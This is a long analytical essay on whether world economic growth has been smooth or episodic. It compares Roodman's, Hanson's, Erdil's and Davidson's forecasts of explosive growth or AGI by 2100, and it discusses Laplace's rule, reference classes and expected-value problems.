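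Growth in gross world product (GWP) fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s. This also counts against Hanson's preferred fit, in which growth should still be rising. An episodic model with a fixed industrial growth rate comes closer, but it does not predict a slowdown either. Population growth fell by about one percentage point between 1968 and 2019, enough to account for more than half of the fall in GWP growth, so the demographic transition can explain much of the smooth model's error.

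### Productivity that grows by addition

Some recent work questions whether modern growth is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In standard theory productivity grows by a constant percentage, but in the paper's additive model it grows by a constant amount, so its percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises.

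If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That increment was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% by 1987, when productivity had doubled, and 1% by 2007. The additive model therefore needs no separate explanation for the productivity slowdown that has long puzzled economists.

Jones and colleagues tested the two models by using each to forecast American productivity ten years ahead, repeatedly, with data that begin in 1890. They scored every forecast by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. They started with 90% credence in the exponential model and updated slowly to avoid overreacting to a few good forecasts. The results were inconclusive until about 1960, then favored the additive model. By the end of the data in 2022, their credence in the additive model was close to 100%. The additive model's average squared error was less than half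 that of the exponential model.

The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of the 23 countries in the main dataset. (The text names Ireland as the exception, but the published errors suggest it was Greece.) Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in a nearly straight line even during their economic miracles. The result for China is ambiguous, because its productivity was stagnant until about 1980 and then began to rise quickly.

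The test did not include a model in which growth accelerates. Such a model would have overestimated productivity since 1960 by even more than the exponential model did. Within the additive periods, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the level of productivity, so B would have to be −1 in an equation like the smooth model's.

Constant increments cannot have lasted throughout history, or the growth rate would have been highest at the beginning. The increments must sometimes increase, and in the American data they roughly tripled in the 1930s. In earlier work, Philippon (2022) divided the history of the most productive economies into three additive periods, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930 and from 1930 to the present. In this division, all the long-run acceleration comes from the breaks between periods.

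This model is also episodic, but growth slows within each period, whereas in Hanson's it holds steady. It describes the past ninety years better than either of the main models. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the models they tested could have predicted the break of the 1930s, and three breaks are too few to say when another is due. Productivity is also only one part of output. As it rises, firms invest in more capital, so output per hour grows faster than productivity.

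The tests also indicate how long it takes to tell growth models apart. Jones and colleagues calculate that if productivity starts out growing at 2% a year and measurement errors are around 1%, the exponential and additive paths become distinguishable after about ten years, assuming a known trend and no breaks. In the real data, the break in the 1930s hid the difference for decades. In 1957 Robert Solow, who founded modern growth accounting, wrote that the percentage growth rate of productivity looked almost constant, as the exponential model assumes, but his data for 1909 to 1949 could not have distinguished that model from the additive one.

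### Why a good fit is not enough

Any curve fits the data if the errors can take any form. Roodman illustrated this in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* by observing that one could propose the Manhattan skyline as a model of population history and attribute every discrepancy to error. A model is testable only if it specifies how its errors should behave, usually that they should be independent of one another. For example, an S-curve that levelled off in 1950 would keep underestimating population as it rose, and that long run of errors in the same direction would show that the curve has the wrong shape.

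Roodman found only one earlier paper in this field, Kremer's, that met this standard. Hanson reported how closely his curves fitted but offered no theory of the errors. Roodman's own errors come in runs, as the observations since 1820 show. His model therefore fails part of the test he recommends, though he made the failure visible.

Hanson's fits also have eight adjustable parameters, four more than Roodman's, and the extra parameters improve the fit even if the model is wrong. Under a common rule of thumb, the Bayesian information criterion, each additional parameter must make the data more likely by a factor equal to the square root of the number of observations. With Hanson's 54 data points, four extra parameters would have to make the data about 2,900 times as likely. Hanson's comparison with a simple hyperbola does not show whether his curves meet this standard.

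Chance can also make smooth growth look episodic. Christiano simulated several growth models with continuous but random acceleration, then fitted two joined exponential curves to the results. The curves fitted well, although the simulated histories contained no change of regime. The bursts of growth in the radiocarbon studies looked to him much like individual runs of such a model. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because fitting a smooth curve to a history of jumps also produces a plausible value of B.

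Because the data leave so much open, the conclusion depends heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Christiano considers continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis. He argued that people take the three-mode model seriously only because tradition treats farming and industry as revolutions, and that this tradition rests on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures. Garfinkel replied that historians' accounts draw on much more than estimates of output. He would be surprised if one equation with a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of varied economic life. He considered the two hypotheses at least comparably plausible and said his credences were not very firm.

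### The debate between Christiano and Erdil

Christiano returned to the question in 2022 with the forecaster Ege Erdil, who had used Hanson's growth modes to estimate when the next mode might begin. Erdil said the smooth model seemed obviously wrong to him, mainly because rich countries had grown steadily for two centuries. His confidence in distinct phases came less from output figures than from general history. Urbanisation, falling birth rates and a move away from authoritarian rule had all arrived along with industry, which he took as a sign of sudden change.

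Christiano replied that an objection to one model means little without a better model, and proposed a contest. Each side would write down a model that assigns probabilities to possible histories. At hundred-year intervals in the historical record, they would fit both models to the data up to that point and use them to predict growth over the next century. The model that assigned higher probabilities to what happened would win. Because each forecast would use only earlier data, extra parameters would bring no automatic advantage. Erdil could choose data for Britain, Europe or the world, and could leave out the uncertain early centuries.

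Christiano expected a smooth model with randomness to score better than a model of growth modes, as it had in his own rough attempts. He admitted that those attempts were not a fair test, because no supporter of growth modes had written down a model that he could score without hindsight.

Erdil sketched an episodic model with five parameters. One sets how many doublings a phase usually lasts, two describe how much faster each new phase is, one sets the size of yearly fluctuations, and one controls how gradual the transitions are. He allowed that the smooth model might still get the better overall score. But he cared more about large accelerations, so he suggested a narrower question: if output took T years to double, what is the chance that it will grow more than eightfold in the next T years?

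With steady exponential growth, output doubles in the time its previous doubling took. In a smooth model with a B of 0.55 and no shocks, it grows about threefold in that time, and B would have to be nearly 0.9 for it to grow eightfold. Asking about eightfold growth therefore picks out the sudden jumps on which the two models differ most. But Christiano counted at most one such jump in the whole record, and Erdil counted two. With so few cases, which model wins would depend mostly on the settings each side chose beforehand.

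The British figures changed Erdil's mind more than the statistical arguments did. He had dated the start of Britain's transition to the early seventeenth century, partly because income per person seemed to break from its trend around mid-century. Total output shows no such break, and he recognised that the English Civil War might have distorted the income figures. He agreed that the British data were evidence for smoother growth rather than distinct phases, and that the picture was less clear than he had thought. He also accepted that a simple sum of exponentials describes the transitions badly.

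Christiano conceded less, but he agreed that the smooth model's errors are correlated. As a simple fix, he suggested adding a term that makes slow or fast growth likely to persist. Erdil thought it dangerous to tune such a term to recent history and then use it to forecast the next 50 or 100 years. He still did not trust the smooth model to predict large jumps, and he said he would return to the contest once he had a good enough model of his own. The exchange ended without a scored comparison.

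## How far the choice of model moves the forecast

The historical record doesn't rule out either model, so a forecaster has to divide credence between them. The division matters more when their forecasts are further apart. Roodman and Garfinkel addressed this in 2020, in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and disagreed less than their readings of history would suggest.

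Roodman was willing to accept that growth has been episodic. He doubted that this alone should change anyone's prior probability of something like a singularity, since Hanson's model can lead to one too. He did put significant weight on the jumps being over, but a forecaster can believe that growth came in jumps without believing that they have ended.

Garfinkel replied that the choice of model should make a difference, though perhaps not a huge one. Someone fully convinced of the episodic model would note that growth has jumped twice and ask how likely it is to jump at least once more. He put that probability above 50%, depending on the prior. That is still high, though lower than an extrapolation of the smooth model would give. The figure assumes the episodic model is right, so it is not his overall credence.

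In a Cold Takes note, Karnofsky explains why his view would change little if the episodic model proved right. He would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, which he expects would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, though it might be delayed into the next. His theoretical argument that full automation would make growth explode does not depend on the historical data, though he would find it somewhat less solid without their support. He also uses history to answer people who say that a long run of steady growth puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break. Either model supports that answer, though the smooth one supports it slightly better.

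Christiano thought the dispute hardly affected his forecast. Judging from history, his answer to whether growth would take off soon was "maybe, maybe not", and he said this would not change even if he accepted Garfinkel's view on every disputed point. The answer is vague, but in giving it he rejected the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He also argued that adding unexplained revolutions to a model makes a forecaster more ignorant, not more confident of steady growth, because if growth sometimes jumps for unknown reasons, it may jump soon. Garfinkel agreed that this followed, and thought the more ignorant view might well be correct.

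Garfinkel's 50% estimate covers the whole future, Karnofsky's claim is about this century, and Roodman wrote about a singularity, which requires more than one jump. The choice of model matters far more for some of these questions than for others.

### Whether growth will ever jump again

A simple way to put a number on Garfinkel's argument is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened on S out of N occasions, the rule gives the chance that it will happen on the next one as

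(S + 1) / (N + 2)

Foraging and farming each gave way to a faster mode, so S and N are both 2, and the chance that industry will do the same is 3/4.

The result depends little on which jumps a forecaster counts. It is 2/3 for someone who distrusts the evidence on foraging and counts only the Industrial Revolution, and 4/5 for someone who follows Hanson in adding the growth of animal brains.

The forecast depends more on the starting probability than on the choice of model. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that a growth mode will give way to a faster one. A forecaster who starts with a lower probability f can use a generalised version of the rule, (S + 1) / (N + 1/f), where S is the number of jumps in N opportunities. If f is 1/10, two jumps out of two raise the chance of a third only to 25%. In this version, Garfinkel's "above 50%" requires f to be above 1/4.

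A singularity needs many more jumps. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least k more is 3/(k + 3), which gives 75% for one, 60% for two and 43% for four. The chance of an endless series is zero, whereas under Roodman's model a singularity is almost certain. This difference matters less in practice, because physical limits would stop growth under either model, and a few jumps of the size Hanson expects would be enough to reach them.

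### Whether it will jump by 2100

Most forecasters want to know how likely a jump is in a particular period. Hanson's sample dates for the next jump run from 1963 to 2162, which gives little guidance about this century. In 2022, Erdil used the same history to calculate a probability.

1. A mode has a fixed chance of ending in each doubling of output, however long it has already lasted. Call this rate λ. The number of doublings in a mode then follows an exponential distribution.
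2. Nobody knows λ, so Erdil starts with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude.
3. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5. Two endings in 16.4 doublings make the credence in each value of λ proportional to λe^(−16.4λ).
4. Industry has lasted about ten doublings without ending, which changes this to λe^(−26.4λ).
5. For a given λ, the chance that industry lasts another n doublings is e^(−nλ). Averaging over λ gives (26.4/(26.4 + n))².

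The chance of a jump within the next n doublings is therefore

1 − (26.4/(26.4 + n))²

Two doublings of output give 14%. At 3% growth, output will double about 3.2 times by the end of 2100, which gives 20%. This is less than Karnofsky's "good chance" suggests.

Erdil also tried the Pareto, a heavier-tailed distribution in which a mode becomes less likely to end the longer it has lasted. The table compares the two distributions, and its dates assume growth of 3% a year.

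| Further doublings | Date reached | Chance of a jump, exponential | Chance of a jump, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2050 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 2074 | 14% | 5% |
| 3.2 | 2100 | 20% | 7% |
| 5 | 2144 | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 2261 | 47% | 17% |

The exponential version reaches even odds after about 11 more doublings, late in the 2200s. The Pareto version takes about 175 doublings, by which time output would have grown by a factor of more than 10^52. Erdil preferred the exponential because the number of doublings is already a logarithm of output, so a heavy tail puts a lot of weight on growth that is probably physically impossible. But a physical limit would only mean that the industrial mode must end somehow. It could end in stagnation, while both of Erdil's versions allow it to end only in a jump.

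Ten doublings is a high count for industry. Halving Roodman's figure for world output in 2019 ten times gives $72 billion, slightly less than output in 1 CE if Maddison's income estimate and the atlas's population figure are right. Erdil took his numbers from Hanson, whose data include an allowance for new goods. The count hardly affects the result, though. With seven doublings instead of ten, the chance of a jump by 2100 is 22%.

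A bigger problem is that Erdil's formula approaches 100% as n grows, which makes another jump certain eventually. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another jump at only 75%, but doesn't account for how long industry has already lasted. We can combine the two by starting from 75% and updating on industry's ten doublings so far. The chance of industry lasting that long is (16.4/26.4)², or 39%, if a faster mode will eventually replace it, and 100% if none ever will. The update lowers the probability that another jump ever comes from 75% to 54%, just within Garfinkel's "above 50%", and the probability of one by 2100 from 20% to 11%.

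### Counting doublings or years

Erdil's result depends most of all on his decision to measure time in doublings. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give a formula that makes this easy to see. They wanted to fix a flaw in Laplace's rule, whose answers depend on how a forecaster divides up time. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if each trial is a decade, but 11/21 if each trial is a year.

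Their solution treats time as continuous. If S events have occurred in a period of length T that opens with the first of them, the chance of no event in a further time t is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

Erdil applied this formula to growth modes, with S at 2 and T at 26.4 doublings. But T can equally be measured in years. Growth has jumped twice in the 12,000 years or so since farming began, and 2100 is 74 years away, so the formula then gives about a 1% chance of another jump by 2100.

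| Clock | Time covered so far | Time until 2100 | Chance of a jump by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output | 26.4 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Years since farming began | 12,000 | 74 | 1% |
| Years since foraging began | 2 million | 74 | 0.007% |

All three rows use the same two jumps but differ in how long the rest of this century is relative to the past. It is about an eighth as long as the past in doublings, but less than a hundredth as long in years, even with foraging left out. The choice of clock also determines how much other evidence a forecaster would need to reach even odds. A forecaster who starts at 20% needs evidence that is about four times as likely if a jump is coming by 2100 as if it is not, while one who starts at 1% needs evidence that is about 80 times as likely.

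Sevilla and Erdil add an imaginary extra event when the period does not begin with a real one. The count in doublings starts with foraging, before either jump, so applying their rule strictly would raise the 20% estimate to 29%. They warn that the extra event makes forecasts aggressive, especially when there is little data.

Supporters of the smooth model measure time in doublings because in their model growth depends on the size of the economy, not on the date. Christiano suggested, without using the equation, that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. He would test this by starting from many points in history and looking a few doublings ahead from each.

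The episodic model's figures are also evidence for counting in doublings rather than years. In Hanson's fit, foraging and farming lasted a similar number of doublings, but foraging lasted two million years and farming about seven thousand. If modes had a fixed chance of ending each year, there would be a less than 1% chance of two modes differing this much in length. This is the best reason to prefer the 20% estimate to the 1% estimate, although it rests on two modes and on ancient population figures that are mostly guesswork.

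A forecaster who measures time in doublings of output has to forecast ordinary growth before forecasting a jump, because slower growth makes a jump by any given date less likely. If the world economy grew at 1% a year instead of 3%, output would double only about once by 2100, and Erdil's formula would give an 8% chance of a jump. If output stopped growing altogether, as Hanson now expects once population falls, the cumulative chance of a jump would stop rising.

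### Starting from a lower probability

Forecasters of AI have faced the same two problems, the choice of clock and the high starting point of Laplace's rule. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when someone might develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He asked what a forecaster could reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and were told only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet succeeded.

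Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, but its starting point is implausible. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that researchers applying the rule in 1956 would have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson therefore chose the probability for the first year by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that whole scientific fields have tried to build. His best guess was about 1/300. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the following year is

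1 / (300 + n)

By 2020, after 64 failures, the annual chance had fallen only from 1/300 to 1/364. Under Laplace's rule, it had fallen from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who expected a hard problem learns little from a few decades without a solution. The lower starting point gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. It rose to 15% when he instead counted each 1% increase in the computing power that developers had used for their largest system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so a few years contained many trials. After combining the three ways of counting trials and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by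 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

He also considered the objection that the count of years should start much earlier, since people have tried to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. If the count starts in 5000 BC and every year has equal weight, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%. But far more changes in a modern year than in an ancient one, so he gave modern years more weight.

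| How each year counts | Modern years' worth of trials, 5000 BC to 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | about 7,000 | 0.2% |
| By world population | 168 | 2.9% |
| By growth in world output | 220 | 2.7% |
| By technological progress | 139 | 3.1% |

Weighting years by growth in output is nearly the same as counting doublings. It makes the forecast about twelve times as high as weighting all years equally does. The gap between 20% and 1% for growth jumps is larger but has the same cause. The three weighted figures are close together, so a forecaster who agrees that ancient years should count for less does not need to decide exactly how much less.

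In a comparison that concerns growth jumps more directly, Davidson assumed that two past developments had transformed work and society, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an annual chance of about 1/130, which he used as an upper limit for AGI because AGI is only one of the things that could transform society. If the annual chance stayed at 1/130, the cumulative chance would reach 44% by 2100. Erdil's formula implies a present rate of about 1/310 a year at 3% growth. Two past events can thus support 1%, 20% or 44% by 2100, depending on what the forecaster measures time in and how the calculation treats the long wait since the last event.

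Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100 does little to confirm Erdil's 20% for a growth jump by the same date, because the match is mostly a coincidence. AGI might arrive without making growth explosive, and a jump might have some other cause. Davidson also deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, so his figure does not reflect the rapid progress since 2021.

### Dividing credence between the models

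A forecaster who is unsure which model is right can average the models' forecasts, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. The figures below only illustrate this method, and no one has defended them as a set of estimates.

| Reading of history | Explosive growth by 2100 | Explosive growth ever |
|---|---|---|
| Literal smooth model | 100% | 100% |
| Discounted smooth model | 50% | 80% |
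| Episodic model | 20% | 75% |
| One-off transition | 5% | 20% |

In the literal smooth model, which applies the equation unchanged, growth starts at 3% and passes 30% by 2100 if B is above about 0.4. All four of Roodman's estimates of B for gross world product (GWP) meet that condition, though the lowest, 0.43, only just does. The discounted version adjusts for sixty years in which growth has not sped up. It assumes that something broke the feedback loop and that the loop has a 50% chance of restarting in time for growth to pass 30% by 2100. With B at 0.55, acceleration would have to resume by about 2045.

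The figures for the episodic model come from Erdil's formula and Laplace's rule, and they count any jump as explosive growth. A jump has to multiply today's growth rate by ten to reach 30% a year. Both past jumps were larger than that, but one of Hanson's extrapolations gives a doubling time of four years, which is growth of less than 30%. The row for a one-off transition includes a small probability of explosive growth from unprecedented causes, because there is no past pattern to extrapolate under that reading.

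| Literal smooth | Discounted smooth | Episodic | One-off | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 60% | 88% |
| 20% | 0 | 80% | 0 | 36% | 80% |
| 20% | 0 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 35% | 78% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 26% | 76% |
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 54% |

Cutting the weight on the literal smooth model from 50% to 20%, and giving the difference to the episodic model, lowers the chance of explosive growth by 2100 from 60% to 36%. The chance that it ever happens falls only from 88% to 80%. The forecast changes by the amount of weight moved times the gap between the two models' forecasts, and that gap is 80 percentage points for growth by 2100 but 25 for growth at any time.

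Roodman and Garfinkel were therefore both right about the question they had in mind. Whether growth will ever explode depends little on whether past growth was smooth or came in jumps, and much more on whether the jumps are over. Moving 40 points of credence from the episodic model to a one-off transition lowers the chance of explosive growth ever happening from 80% to 58%, but lowers the chance of it happening by 2100 only from 36% to 30%.

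The gap for 2100 also shrinks if a forecaster discounts the smooth model's prediction instead of taking it literally. The same cut from 50% to 20% then lowers the forecast from 35% to 26%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the models depends on whether the forecaster believes the smooth model's date, which has kept moving later for sixty years.

Other choices within the episodic model can change the table as much as the weights do. If the industrial era's long duration is treated as evidence that it may be the last, the episodic model's forecast becomes 11% by 2100 and 54% ever. Cutting the literal smooth model's weight then lowers the combined forecast from 55% to 29% for 2100 and from 77% to 63% for the whole future. If the forecaster counts in years instead of doublings, the episodic model contributes almost nothing this century, and the combined forecast for 2100 falls from 51%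 to 21%.

By contrast, the weights make no difference to expected future output. Roodman noted that expected future output in his model is infinite, so mixing even a tiny amount of his model into a forecast of stagnation makes the expected value of the mixture infinite too. He took this as a reason to give extreme outcomes more weight. But the expected value is infinite whether the forecaster gives his model a credence of 1% or 50%, so it can't be used to choose between those credences.

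## How much weight an extrapolation from history deserves

Both growth models project past growth forward and ignore most details of the present. Psychologists have good evidence that forecasts of this kind are often more accurate than detailed ones, but that evidence comes from cases that are far more alike than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

### The case for outside views

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to use everything they could learn about how similar cases had turned out. People who plan in detail tend to imagine things going well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes two experiments that support the advice. In one, people who were asked exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while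 people who were asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they usually had with similar work.

Roodman applied the same advice to the world economy. He began with a reasonable inside view, in which population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100, even in the United Nations' high projection. If income per person rises at 1.7% a year, as it has in the United States, world output will then grow by about 2.4% a year. Roodman compared this with a much longer record in which the growth rate has changed greatly. He thought forecasters improve when a conflicting estimate makes them re-examine their assumptions, but he did not want the outside view to replace the inside one. In the discussion of *Does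 Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he conceded that the evidence for outside views mostly concerns the immediate future.

The advice doesn't help forecasters choose a growth model, because Roodman counted both models as outside views, along with forecasts based on how bacteria multiply. Even the 2.4% forecast, his example of an inside view, is largely an extrapolation of two centuries of steady growth in one country. A forecaster who wants an outside view still has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to use.

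### Rival reference classes

| Reference class | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| World growth over all of economic history | Explosive growth around the middle of this century |
| Growth in rich countries over the past 150 years | World growth of 2.5% a year or less |
| Past changes of growth mode | Another jump at an uncertain date, perhaps to a doubling time of weeks |
| Past predictions of a transformed world | No transformation |
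| Past booms in AI | Disappointment, with human-level AI still far off |

Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side can answer the other's reference class with a different one. A commenter had told him to dismiss the idea of an AI-driven singularity because it belonged in the same class as beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry, while Yudkowsky preferred to compare it to the origin of life. He pointed out that once the outcome is known, people will be able to say that whichever class gave the right answer was obviously the relevant one.

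The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how well people predict transformations rather than how often they happen. Hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural or industrial revolutions, so a reference class made up of predictions leaves out the two largest changes in the historical record.

The history of AI forecasts has a similar problem, because it is closer to one failed forecast than to a long series of them. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) draws on a review that found one main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

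Hanson has used different reference classes for different questions. He used past growth modes to forecast the speed of the next one, but AI Impacts reports that he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the AI boom at the time did not seem different from earlier ones. AI systems have improved a great deal since he made that comparison.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts, mostly from 2008, about how machine intelligence would arrive. Hanson treated it as the likely next transition after animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He judged from the timing of those four that another was perhaps already overdue, and that it would take a few years at most. The economy would then double in between a week and a month.

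Yudkowsky agreed that past results are the best guide to when a student will finish an essay, a case he compared to drawing balls from the same barrel. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before one has flown because they know how each part behaves. He thought neither method worked when the underlying causes were changing. Forecasters then have to use what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about causes and drawing rough conclusions only when the arguments heavily favor one side.

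His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. In 2008 he would not have bet against the trend continuing to 2015. But the trend was the work of human engineers, so he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once machines could think a million times faster than people. He expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much. He thought Hanson's extrapolation had the same weakness, because it projected a pattern without explaining why the transitions had occurred or whether the same causes were still at work.

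Yudkowsky asked Hanson, the method's main advocate, how surprised he would be if the pattern broke. Hanson gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 that it would not continue roughly as before. Applying this large discount to Erdil's 20% chance of a jump by 2100 would reduce it to between 10% and 15%, not counting jumps caused by something outside the pattern.

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface patterns and deep causes. He argued that every comparison leaves out some details, and that whether those details matter depends on the comparison's purpose. The colour of a hammer is irrelevant to how hard it hits but important if someone wants to decorate a wall with it. He relied on concepts from research on economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky had devised his own.

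Yudkowsky replied that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly settles the question in advance. He had a point, since Panov and Growiec listed quite different past jumps. But his own comparison with the origin of life, unlike Hanson's, gives no growth rate or date that events could contradict.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one project would pull far ahead of everyone else than about whether growth would accelerate. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson noted that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while the gains from farming and industry spread more widely because people could copy one another. Neither growth model helps answer this question, because both describe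 only total output.

### Analogies, trends and reference classes

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term “outside view”. It originally meant estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. By 2021 he had heard people use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. He lists a forecast of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra under both “outside” and “inside” methods.

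His main complaint is that people trust these other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. The experiments on shopping and essays support counting similar cases, but not extending a curve for world output, which is one of the uses he lists.

Kokotajlo's terms help classify the growth forecasts. Roodman's is a trend extrapolation. Hanson's is closer to an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities. Garfinkel does count past cases to estimate that growth will probably jump again, but he has only two.

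One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that a widely misused term can still be useful, and that people could ask each other what they mean by it. Another reader agreed that calling Hanson's model an outside view overstated the strength of its reasoning, but still found the terms helpful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. That is a sensible use, provided nobody assumes that arguments based on patterns are more reliable.

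### Curves fitted after a recent speed-up

Garfinkel gave a general reason to distrust the smooth model's forecast. When something has recently begun to grow much faster, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits acceptably. But he suspected that such curves usually predict badly, because the speed-up is more often a one-time change.

The smooth model's rule, g = sY^B, has two constants, s and B, so it can match any two growth rates observed at two different sizes. If growth was faster at the larger size, B will be above 0 and the curve will reach infinity in finite time, whatever caused the speed-up.

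Hanson's figures can be used to test the second half. In his preferred fit, farming overtook foraging in 4856 BCE, and the speed-up corresponds to a B of 0.89. At that B, a forecaster who saw output doubling every 909 years would have expected it to become infinite about 1,500 years later, around 3400 BCE. But the growth rate in Hanson's fit stays nearly level for some 6,000 years. The same kind of forecast failed after industrialisation, because population growth began to slow decades before von Foerster's date.

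Both cases favour Garfinkel, although the first is partly circular because Hanson's curve assumes steady growth within a mode. There are also only two of them, and Garfinkel did not count how often such curves fail elsewhere. A proper test would need a set of quantities whose growth had recently sped up, chosen without knowing what happened next.

The farming case also shows the limits of Garfinkel's rule. A forecaster who treated the change in 4856 BCE as a one-time event would have been right for thousands of years, but growth eventually jumped again. The rule is a good reason to distrust the smooth model's date, but a much weaker reason to think growth will never speed up again.

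The smooth model also has to match three growth rates, those of foraging, farming and industry. The value of B that matches the first jump, from foraging to farming, need not match the second, from farming to industry. Hanson's figures give 0.89 for the first and between 0.70 and 0.78 for the second at observed growth rates. Two unrelated jumps could easily have differed more, so this is evidence of a regular pattern, but it is weak because the earliest growth rates depend on guesses about population.

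### Testing a theory and extending a curve

Garfinkel also separated two reasons for fitting a growth curve. One is to test Kremer's theory that growth sped up because more people had more ideas. Every theory of the Industrial Revolution has to account for the acceleration of the past few centuries, so Garfinkel thought only earlier data could show whether Kremer's was better than the others. The other is to forecast, and a forecaster has no reason to leave out recent data. Someone can therefore reject Kremer's explanation and still extend the curve. Garfinkel thought this made sense in principle, but it did not change his views much.

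He illustrated his doubts about the theory with a thought experiment. Imagine the world of 10,000 BCE on a larger planet, with as many people as in 2020 but the same technology as before. In the general form of Kremer's model, with P for population and A for technology, the growth rate of technology is

aP^b × A^(c−1)

where a, b and c are constants. If c is below 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The hunter-gatherers' technology would then improve faster, in percentage terms, than that of the modern world with the same population. Garfinkel found this hard to believe, though he admitted that he was stretching the theory unfairly.

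Roodman replied that theories and curves are hard to separate, because a theory usually implies a curve. He also thought Garfinkel had read Kremer too narrowly, because economists count institutions and culture as technology, since these affect how much a society can produce from given resources. More people can mean more societies trying different arrangements and learning from one another. This broader reading makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost anything that raises output would count as technology.

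A comment on *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that Kremer also compared societies that had been isolated from one another, to test whether those with larger starting populations had made faster technological progress. That test does not depend on a long series of world totals.

Defenders of the smooth model attribute the lack of recent acceleration to the demographic transition, but that explanation works only if the theory is right about population. Forecasters who reject the theory but still want to extend the curve can't use this explanation, so they have to count sixty years of slower growth as evidence against the curve.

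### When expected output is infinite

Roodman argued that giving his model even a tiny weight makes expected future output infinite, and he thought this should raise the perceived odds of extreme outcomes. Expected output is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. Some futures in his model include a singularity, where output becomes infinite, and any positive probability of infinite output makes the average infinite.

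Expected output in the model is infinite even a week from now, because random shocks can push output to infinity in any period, however short, although the chance of this happening within a week is minute. Expected output is also infinite under any policy that leaves some chance of a singularity, so a government could not use it to choose between two such policies.

The infinity also comes from a part of the model that Roodman does not believe. He points out that real technology and investment advance in steps, that people would change how much they save and consume as growth exploded, and that energy limits production. He writes that treating growth as continuous may be good enough at 1% a year, but perhaps not at 1% an hour.

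A weaker version of the argument still holds if output has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 9,000 times present output, roughly the figure implied by the earlier comparison with sunlight. With steady growth of 3% a year, output in 2100 would be about nine times its present level. If a forecaster assigns a 99% chance to that outcome and a 1% chance to output reaching the ceiling by then, expected output is about 99 times the present level, and over 90% of that comes from the 1% chance. The forecaster's credence now matters as well, because raising it from 1% to 2% nearly doubles expected output.

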